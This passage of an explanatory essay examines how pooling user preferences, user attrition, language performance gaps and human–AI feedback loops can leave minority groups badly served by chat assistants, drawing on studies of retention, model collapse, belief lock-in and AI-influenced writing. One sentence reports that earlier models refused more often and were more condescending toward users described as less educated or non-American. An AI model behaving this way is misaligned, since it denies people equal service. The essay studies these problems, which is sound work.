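This matters only if groups of users prefer different answers. The largest direct test is HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers ran it for Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or called it a tie. The study covered 28 models, and the researchers weighted the results to match census data.

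Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first in both countries. A company that chose between these two models using young Americans' votes would release the one that older people like less. ChatGPT's logs are also skewed toward the young, because young adults send a large share of the messages.

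Many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so their ranks can exaggerate the differences between them. Participants also compared whole models on topics of their own choosing, and over 70% of the conversations were requests for information. The study therefore provides little evidence about value-laden questions, where disagreement might be greater. On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, perhaps because few of their conversations raised such issues.

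The more serious gap in the evidence for the claim about advantaged groups is that HUMAINE did not divide people by income or education. It shows that groups can disagree enough to change which model wins, but not that richer or better-educated people want different answers from everyone else.

Disagreement within groups may be larger than disagreement between them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. Giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight would not address most of that disagreement. The same study found that when language models simulate survey respondents, political views appear to explain 60% or more of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. Simulated groups may therefore be much more uniform than real ones, which is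 a reason to be careful with experiments like Chakraborty and colleagues', in which a language model simulates the annotators.

Some apparent disagreement may not reflect preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes pick an answer without having a settled view, and that developers should find out how often this happens before they try to combine people's views.

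### When pooling does little harm

Pooling usually helps on questions with a right answer. Suppose A gives the correct date of a battle and B a wrong one, and every rater, regardless of group, picks the correct date 66% of the time. The pooled share is 0.66, as in the dinner example, and with β = 0.1 training again produces A 99.9% of the time. Here everyone should want that result, because training has turned many unreliable judgements into a reliable answer.

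Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. If hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average value, as it should. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) concludes that developers should resolve disagreement on tasks with observable answers and preserve it on subjective ones.

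Companies also rely less on people's choices where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. Pooling users' choices may therefore give a minority an assistant whose tone, assumptions and advice suit other people better, but it is unlikely to make the assistant worse at arithmetic.

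The line between facts and tastes isn't always clear. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that learns only "1957" would discard "1963", which has a good historical basis and may be the more natural answer for someone from Sabah.

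Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, mostly on value-laden topics, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a similar figure, about 80%. The study does show that an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. In such cases, users who would have preferred the losing answer give up less than the comparison suggests.

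In principle, a company can tell whether raters disagree because of error or differing tastes by showing some of them the same pair of answers twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first choice. If everyone is unreliable and picks A 66% of the time, people will repeat their choice about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). In the dinner example, where the raters have steady but opposite tastes, they will do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A single anonymous choice from each person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but companies that keep ratings by account could run this test.

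## Whether badly served users leave and take their data with them

Pooling can leave a minority with an assistant that suits other people better. If those users give up on it, the company loses their prompts and ratings, and trains the next model on data from people closer to the majority. That model may then suit the minority even less, which is one way a small gap between groups could grow from one model generation to the next.

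### A model of users leaving

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, put this argument into mathematical form four years before ChatGPT. Their opening example was a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Their model works in rounds:

1. Group k has λ_k users, and its share of the data is λ_k divided by the total number of users.
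2. The company trains the system to minimise the average loss (error or dissatisfaction) over all users, so larger groups count for more.
3. Each group has its own average loss, R_k. A fraction ν(R_k) of the group stays, and this fraction falls as the loss rises.
4. A number b_k of new members join, and the company retrains on whoever is there.

The number of users in the next round is

λ_k(next) = λ_k · ν(R_k) + b_k

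Suppose an assistant has one adjustable feature, its formality, from 0 (casual) to 1 (formal). Everyone in group A wants 0 and everyone in group B wants 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the one they want, so the setting with the lowest average loss equals B's share of the users. Each round, the fraction of each group that stays is 1 minus its loss, and 100 new people join each group.

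| Round | Users in A | Users in B | A's share | Loss in A | Loss in B | Stay in A | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 320 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 403 | 205 |
| 2 | 503 | 305 | 62% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 432 | 187 |
| 3 | 532 | 287 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 466 | 166 |
| 4 | 566 | 266 | 68% | 0.10 | 0.46 | | |

Group B's share falls from 40% to 32% in three rounds, although the same number of newcomers join each group and the company always picks the setting that is best on average.

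### When equal shares are unstable

If each group starts with 400 users, the setting is 0.5, both losses are 0.25, and the 100 people who leave each group are exactly replaced by the 100 who join. But this balance is fragile. If A gets slightly ahead, say by 401 to 399, the gap is multiplied each round by

0.75 + 0.5 · s

where s is the extra fraction of users who leave for each extra unit of loss. The 0.75 is the part of the old gap that carries over because most users stay, and the second term comes from the setting moving towards the larger group. In the example s is 1, so the gap grows by 25% a round. If users cared less about formality and s were 0.4, the multiplier would be 0.95 and the gap would slowly close. This multiplier plays the same role as a in the equation for the loop in the first section.

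For K groups with equal shares and equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the balance is unstable whenever

ρ > K · (1 − ν) / s

where 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave each round. The number ρ measures how much a small change in the groups' shares, after retraining, helps one group at another's expense. In the formality example ρ is 1 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.5, so the condition holds.

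Instability therefore requires both a conflict between the groups and users who respond strongly to quality. If one model can serve both groups equally well, ρ is close to zero. A Swahili prompt shows which language to use, so improving the model's English need not worsen its Swahili. But a preference for formality often doesn't show in the prompt, and then a single default has to serve groups that want different things. The theory may thus fit unstated preferences better than languages.

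Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a simple classifier with two groups that started out equal in size and similar in accuracy. Chance fluctuations eventually put one group behind, and in most runs its accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. At GPT-4o's pace of five updates a year, 300 rounds would take 60 years. However, a group that starts out smaller can fall behind without a chance fluctuation.

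One experiment studied user retention with autocomplete. Researchers trained basic next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Then 1,000 crowd workers each copied out ten tweets, in either African-American or standard American English, with help from one of the predictors. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds. With ordinary training, retention for African-American English was about 70%, compared with 85% for a method designed to protect badly served groups.

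Nobody in this experiment left, and the workers who copied a dialect did not necessarily speak it. Their comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training objective did not reflect this, so the errors a company minimises may not be the ones that drive people away. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) allows for different reasons to stay, such as getting a loan approved, in the case of an applicant who would not otherwise return to the lender.

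*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to translation systems and chatbots. People need internet access to use these products and correct them, so feedback favours the views and languages of those who have it. Anyone can correct Google Translate, for example, but if most corrections concern widely used languages, the gap between those languages and others grows. People who get a useless or offensive answer are also less likely to come back, so developers receive less data from them. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but the paper gives no figures on who stopped using a product.

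### Who gets worse answers

Good evidence shows that models serve some groups worse than others, especially speakers of certain languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) averaged the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, an exam-style test in many languages. The average was 64.6% in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages.

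These gaps do not follow income closely. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) reports that five models averaged 70.9% on teaching tasks in English, 67.4% in Arabic, 63.1% in Hindi, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu. The models scored lower in Czech than in Hindi, although Czechs are much richer on average than Hindi speakers. Some of the variation in scores may come from poor translations of the test material rather than from the models.

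Gaps can also close quickly. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% on a general knowledge test in English and about 50% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. But Japan is a rich country with a lot of digital text, so this is weak evidence about the prospects for Telugu.

Many people write to assistants in English as a second language, and their fluency affects the answers they get. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at skill levels from 1 to 4. The levels covered five qualities, including the development of ideas, vocabulary and spelling. 34 open-weight models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and another model scored the answers out of five, using a good translation of each request to tell what the user had meant.

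Answers were 0.04 to 0.14 points better when the prompt was one level higher on one of these qualities. A model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better, so the largest fluency effect was about two thirds as big as the effect of a tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they responded to poorly organised prompts with less well organised text. This is a particular problem for someone who wants help with an email because their English is weak.

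Part of the effect may be unavoidable, since a prompt with less developed ideas gives any reader less to work with. The errors were also machine-generated imitations of a learner's English, and the marking model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.55). Still, Zhou and colleagues found broadly similar results when they compared prompts with closely matched meanings. They tested only the first reply. A less fluent user may get an equally good answer after several corrections, though this takes more time and effort. If so, that user also gives the company more feedback than a fluent one, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

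The evidence on education and country of origin is older. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B made more errors, refused more often and were more condescending when the biography described someone less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Assistants have improved a lot since, and few users introduce themselves this way, so the size of the effect could be very different today.

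*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how auditors could test whether a chatbot's quality of service varies by dialect, by putting the same prompts into different dialects and comparing the replies. The right measure of quality depends on the product. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, is meant to guide students without giving away the answer, so an audit that counted every withheld answer as a failure would penalize it for working as intended.

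### Whether worse answers drive people away

Gaps in quality change the training data only if people respond to them, and that response is much harder to show than the gaps themselves. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared AI use in 147 countries and other economies. In countries whose main language has little digital text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this difference in use reflected other differences between the countries. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the level in these countries.

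The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods that Misra and colleagues tried gave intervals that just include zero. They also assigned each country one main language. Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as well served because of Portuguese and French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. This probably makes the estimate too low.

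Even so, this is some of the better evidence that people respond to how well AI handles their language, though it doesn't show that they leave. The figures count current users, so we can't tell people who tried AI and gave up from people who never started. In Hashimoto's model, people who give up lower retention, while people who never start lower the number of newcomers. If only newcomers are scarce, and their number doesn't depend on the AI's quality, the result is a gap that lasts but doesn't keep growing.

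Misra and colleagues also tested whether the language gap grew between 2024 and 2025. They found almost no change (0.08 points), but the interval ran from −1.2 to 2.0 points, so the gap could have halved or nearly doubled without the test detecting it.

Some badly served users may switch languages instead of leaving. Daepp and Slaughter examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was high compared with the share of the population that knows English. Languages in which models scored below about 65% on MMLU-ProX generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

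If users are switching to English, the company keeps them but loses the data it would need to improve its model in their first language. Those with weaker English may also get worse answers, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. But early users in these countries may instead have been unusually well educated and comfortable in English. Daepp and Slaughter also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, which removed most of the people who tried Copilot and quickly gave up.

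*Worth the Wait?* (2026) comes closer to measuring departures, although it concerns speed rather than quality. It uses conversations from compar:IA, a site where visitors compare models, to estimate the effect of delays caused by congestion at the model's provider. When answers took about twice as long as usual, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by roughly 1.4 percentage points. The share who returned within seven days fell by about 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. An annoying experience may therefore shorten a conversation, and so reduce the data it produces, without keeping the person away. However, visitors to a comparison site expect to test models and may be more patient than other users.

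Meta's A/B tests of its AI characters are stronger evidence that the model affects use, but they do not show whether some groups respond differently from others. These studies do not establish that badly served groups leave because of the answers they get, though the assumption is plausible. Daepp and Slaughter suggest studying this when improved models are released. If a new model were much better in Telugu but not in English, a company could check whether Telugu speakers became more likely to return while English speakers did not.

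### Why longer-standing Claude users succeed more often

In Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The difference could partly be because badly served users had already left.

Differences in tasks explain only part of the gap between longer-standing and newer users. Longer-standing users might choose tasks that Claude does well. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

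Anthropic leans towards the explanation that people get better at using Claude with practice. But a gap of about this size could arise solely because less successful users leave. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If nobody improves, but 70% of the more successful half and 30% of the other half are still using Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is 74%, which is 4 points higher.

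The data cannot separate these explanations, because Anthropic compared different people at one time instead of following the same people. Both could be true. If people who get poor results leave, that supports the assumption about retention, but if practice improves results, early adopters gain an advantage even when nobody leaves. Following a group of new users for a year, including those who quit, would help settle the question.

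### When every model improves

Hashimoto's model also assumes that the company trains only on data from the users who remain. Chat assistants have other sources of training data, so losing a group of users removes only part of the relevant data. A company can keep a shrinking group's share of the sample constant by setting a target for the group's language. But Meta's experiment with recent and older prompts suggests that the group's old conversations are a poor substitute for new ones.

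The same amount of data may also help some groups less. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) reports that after one pass of training on new information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 40% in English but only 5% in Turkmen. If training on conversations works similarly, Turkmen speakers would need to supply more data than English speakers for the same improvement, and there are far fewer of them. The paper predicts that such users may lose confidence in AI.

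Improving the model for everyone weakens the loop. In the formality example, halving everyone's loss reduces the growth of a small gap from 25% to 12.5% a round, so the gap still grows, but more slowly. Suppose that a fifth of the people who would otherwise have stayed also leave every round for unrelated reasons, such as a new job. With the original losses, the multiplier is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the gap persists. With the losses halved, it is 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9, and the gap closes. Better models can therefore shrink the gap even if they still serve one group better than the other.

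Rising adoption in poorly served countries also counts against a strong loop. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But new users can mask the loss of existing ones. If 300 people in a country start using an assistant and 200 give up, the number of users still rises by 100. The company would then have more conversations from that country, but many would come from new users and few from people who had stayed long enough to show it what a good answer looked like.

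## Whether models learn from people they have already influenced

Even if no users left, the data could change because the users had changed. People pick up phrases, habits and opinions from an assistant, and the next model may train on what they write afterwards. A slant in one model could then return in its successor's training data, where it would look like an independent human preference. For this to happen, the model has to influence people and the next model has to learn from those people, but most studies test only one of these steps.

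### Training on a model's own labels

In the simplest version of the loop, the model's output goes directly into the next round of training. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, considered a website where some users tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's tags. The developers start with photos tagged by people. In each round, they add m photos tagged by people and k tagged by the latest model, then train a new model on the whole collection.

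Suppose that many photos show women in hospital clothes, with nothing to indicate whether they are doctors or nurses, and that people tag two thirds of them as nurses. A model that always picks the likelier tag will call every one of these women a nurse. If people tag one new photo in five and the model tags the rest, the share of new photos with the tag "nurse" is

0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 93%

and the whole collection drifts from 67% towards that figure. A model that called a random two thirds of the women nurses would leave the share at 67%. It would also be wrong more often (44% of the time instead of 33%), so developers who look only at accuracy will prefer the model that distorts the data.

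Taori and Hashimoto call a training method calibrated if the model's output has about the same slant as its training data. Let δ be the most by which a model exceeds the slant of its data. In the long run, models supply a fraction f = k/(m + k) of the collection. If one model's slant exceeds people's own by d_t, the slant of the data exceeds it by about f·d_t, and the next model adds at most δ:

d_{t+1} = f · d_t + δ

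This equation has the same form as the one for the loop in the first section, with f in place of a. As long as people tag some of the new photos, f is below 1 and the excess stops growing at δ/(1 − f), which equals δ(m + k)/m. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the excess never exceeds this limit, provided δ doesn't grow as the collection does. The limit is 5δ if people tag a fifth of the new photos and 2δ if they tag half.

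A limit of this kind is useful only when δ is small, and in an experiment on gender it was not. Researchers trained a model to label the activity in a photo, such as cooking, and whether the person was male or female. In the activities they examined, people had labelled 60% to 80% of the subjects female, and 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% female, so δ was about 20 percentage points and the limit was more than 100%. After 16 rounds of 5,000 new photos each, the share labelled female was 97% when the model labelled four fifths of the new photos and 95% when it labelled half.

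Of the 25 to 27 points of exaggeration, 20 were present in the first model, before any feedback. The feedback loop then strengthened whichever association was already common, so in activities where men were the majority, later models labelled even more of the subjects male.

Other loops were much more stable. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the models labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point in 90 rounds. When GPT-2, an early language model, was trained partly on its own sentence completions, the result depended on the method used to choose words. Searching for the most likely continuation raised the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. Drawing words at random according to the model's probabilities raised it only from 0.4 to 0.6.

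Chat assistants usually draw words at random too, which should help, but it offers little protection if post-training has already put nearly all the probability on the majority's answer, as in the dinner example.

### Model collapse

Models that train repeatedly on earlier models' output lose information about the original human data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this effect, called model collapse, citing work by Shumailov and colleagues. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one person in 1,000 would answer a question in an unusual way, and a perfectly accurate model writes 1,000 answers for its successor to train on. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is the unusual answer, in which case the successor can't learn it from that data.

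The usual reply is that developers can prevent collapse by keeping human data in the training set. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a relatively small amount is enough, even when synthetic data is abundant. For example, if a tenth of each training set were human and the rest came from the previous model, any gap between the model and the human data would shrink by a tenth each round, leaving about a third of it after ten rounds.

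The number of models also matters. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training data among different numbers of language models and had them train on their own output for ten rounds. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds, and relying on a single dominant model sped up knowledge collapse.

The reply about human data assumes that people's contributions are independent of the models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* questions this, because models may shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. A company could remove all AI-written text from its training set and still keep a message in which someone repeats, in their own words, an opinion they got from a chatbot. The true value of f in the equation above would then be higher than the company thinks.

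### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a population that takes on an AI's beliefs while the AI learns from the population. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. The model has N agents (one AI and N − 1 people), all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and tells the AI what they currently believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends everyone the result, which they combine with their own measurements.

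A trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to another's stated confidence. With three people, it looks like this:

| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trust in | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Person 1's trust in | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's trust in | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3's trust in | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The people don't talk to one another, so the remaining entries are zero.

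The trouble is that people treat the AI's message as new evidence although it contains their own earlier reports. If one person reports one unit of confidence, the AI counts λ1 units of it, and each of the N − 1 people then counts λ2 times that. After one round trip, the group has (N − 1)λ1λ2 units of extra confidence without any new measurement. The threshold is

(N − 1) · λ1 · λ2 = 1

Above the threshold, the echoes grow exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so errors from the early rounds outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the group converges on the truth if it is at or below the threshold and fails to if it is above.

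With N = 101, there are 100 people, and the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust are 0.1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). Each round trip multiplies the echo by 4 if both are 0.2, and shrinks it to a quarter if both are 0.05. The researchers describe exceeding the threshold as a fairly weak condition, since it only requires that people and the AI discount each other by less than a factor of ten.

The condition may be harder to meet in reality than in the model, where the AI adds up its users' confidence and so becomes more certain as the population grows. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1), and the threshold would be λ2 = 1 for a population of any size. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities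 that don't come from imitating people, could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

Developers might also train models not to count the same evidence twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models records of where each report came from. After a piece of evidence had been retold eight times, models trained with their method showed about 90% less unjustified drift in their beliefs than models given ordinary training on the same task. Chat companies rarely have such records, because users don't usually say where they got an opinion.

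### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with beliefs in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1 Nano simulate 100 people and an authority for those people to consult. The four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read all 100 statements of belief and issued a combined one, and the simulated people revised their views according to an assigned level of trust.

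Another model scored each view from 0 to 1. Views on the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to step down started in two groups, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9. On each of the four topics, views ended near one end of the scale.

This covers a form of the whole loop but involves no training, since the authority rereads the beliefs each round. The group also moved to the extremes, which the mathematical model doesn't predict. An authority that only averaged people's views would have left the group near 0.5, so the move probably comes from how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises or responds to opinions.

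Real people may not behave the same way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups passed stories along and revised them. Groups of only AI models lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better.

### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat. They started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year and removed 97,809 that looked like automated use. A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and software arranged them in a tree, from broad groups to specific concepts. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

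Their measure of diversity takes two concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that branch has B, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The score is 1 if the concepts in every pair are unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, messages would score 0.5 if each pair fell within a branch of 1,000.

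The team could test three dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They looked for a sudden change in the slope of the trend at each switch, reasoning that most other influences on users change gradually. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three.

Other results were less clear, and some went the other way:

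- Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- At the last switch, only two of six ways of measuring diversity showed a statistically significant drop, and one pointed to an increase (p = 0.06).
- Diversity fell with greater use among heavy users but rose with greater use among light users. The researchers suggest that new users discover more uses over time, and that people who find the chatbot unhelpful stop using it.

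A change in who was using the site could also produce a drop in diversity. To check this, the team followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each person's identity, the date, language and other factors. Each additional version switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and the team considered the two significant measures secondary because they don't account for the structure of the tree.

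The larger problem is the second step of the loop, because Qiu and colleagues could not confirm that the new versions had trained on comparable user data. They assumed that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general, which is doubtful because many of WildChat's users were probably close to the AI industry. A new version could also narrow people's messages for reasons unrelated to user data, for example by refusing more political requests. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

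Even a firm result would show only a loss of diversity, not whether one group gained an advantage over another. If everybody stopped asking about religion, diversity would fall without one group's views replacing another's, and one group's concerns could replace another's while diversity stayed level. WildChat includes users' languages and locations, so researchers could check whose concepts became rarer at each switch, but this study did not.

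### Experiments on people's judgement

There is much better evidence that AI influences people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified sets as more sad 65% of the time.

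A new group of 50 people then did the task with this network. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they started working with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they had learned the bias.

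When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from how participants thought of the source. When they believed the network was a person, the figure in the last block was only 55.3%.

In this experiment, people's bias rose from about 3 points to an average of 6, and reached 11 by the end. In the equation for the loop, a would be between 2 and 4, well above the threshold above which a gap keeps growing. But the conditions were close to ideal for amplification, because all the network's training data came from biased participants, whose answers were right only 63% of the time.

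Amplification depends heavily on this inconsistency. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with 3% of them switched towards "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight tilt, its output was "more sad" every time. Amplification should therefore be strongest where people's judgements are inconsistent and weakest where the right answer is clear.

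AI can also improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in the answers they gave on their own fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two had equal effects.

A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long such effects last.

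The experiment with faces covers more of the loop than most, because it follows influence from people to an AI and back to people. But nobody then trained a second network on the answers of the people the first had influenced.

### Writing with AI suggestions

A model can change how people write as well as what they believe. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some wrote without AI, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food, and Christmas for the festival.

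The researchers measured how similar Indian and American essays were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. They then compared essays when only one group had used AI, to see which group was moving towards the other. Using AI brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unaided writing than it brought Americans' writing to Indians' unaided writing, though both effects were small.

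A program that guessed the writer's country from these numbers was right 90.6% of the time for text written without AI and 83.5% for text written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Since the emails gave writers little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, the drop suggests that style changed as well as subject. Descriptions of Diwali also became more generic. One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one who used AI wrote of family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

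The evidence that people changed their choices is much weaker. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival, compared with five of the 36 who used AI, almost the same proportion. About 85% of the Indian participants had a degree, and as regular users of an international survey site, they may have known American culture better than most Indians. The effect on other Indians could be larger or smaller.

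A follow-up shows that AI can also move writers towards non-Western styles. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language: one without help, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The Japanese participants' unaided emails were more indirect than the Americans'. Each draft moved people towards its style, and the largest shifts came from the drafts that least matched the writer's culture.

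Some of that pattern is expected, because people who keep most of a draft move further from their own style when the draft starts further from it. The researchers also chose drafts with a strong contrast. In everyday use, the mismatch might be smaller for Japanese speakers, because when the team generated drafts with three current models, Japanese prompts produced much more indirect emails than English prompts did. Indians who write in English don't give the model that language cue.

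Both studies cover only the first half of the loop, in which AI influences people. Nobody trained a model on the resulting essays or emails. Much of this kind of writing might never reach a training set, since most AI companies exclude business accounts from training by default. Text that people publish on the web is more likely to end up in a later model's pretraining data.

Finding the same effect outside the laboratory is difficult. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an apparent finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT's launch, while liberals' had changed much less. Replacing each comment with a random one of similar length removed any real change in content but still reproduced 81% of the difference, so the original measure had mostly tracked comment length. The comparison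 of Indian and American essays is less prone to this error, because the essays were of similar length and the study did not measure a trend over time.

### Whose style a shared model settles on

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out what happens when both halves of the loop operate on writing style. In their model, each writer has a preferred style but moves part of the way towards the assistant's. The company then retrains the assistant on what everyone has written, and the process repeats. The assistant's style settles at

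q* = Σ w_i (1 − c_i) r_i / Σ w_i (1 − c_i)

where r_i is the style that writer i prefers, w_i is the writer's share of the training data, and c_i is how far the writer conforms, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The result is a weighted average of what people prefer, and those who supply more data or conform less count for more.

Suppose that people in group A prefer to phrase 90% of their requests directly, people in group B prefer to phrase only 10% directly, and A supplies 80% of the training data. If everyone moves halfway from their own preference toward the assistant's style, repeated retraining leaves the assistant direct 74% of the time, group A 82%, and group B 42%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 80 points to 40, as it would with an assistant that was never retrained. When everyone conforms equally, retraining changes the style that people move toward but not how far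 apart the groups end up.

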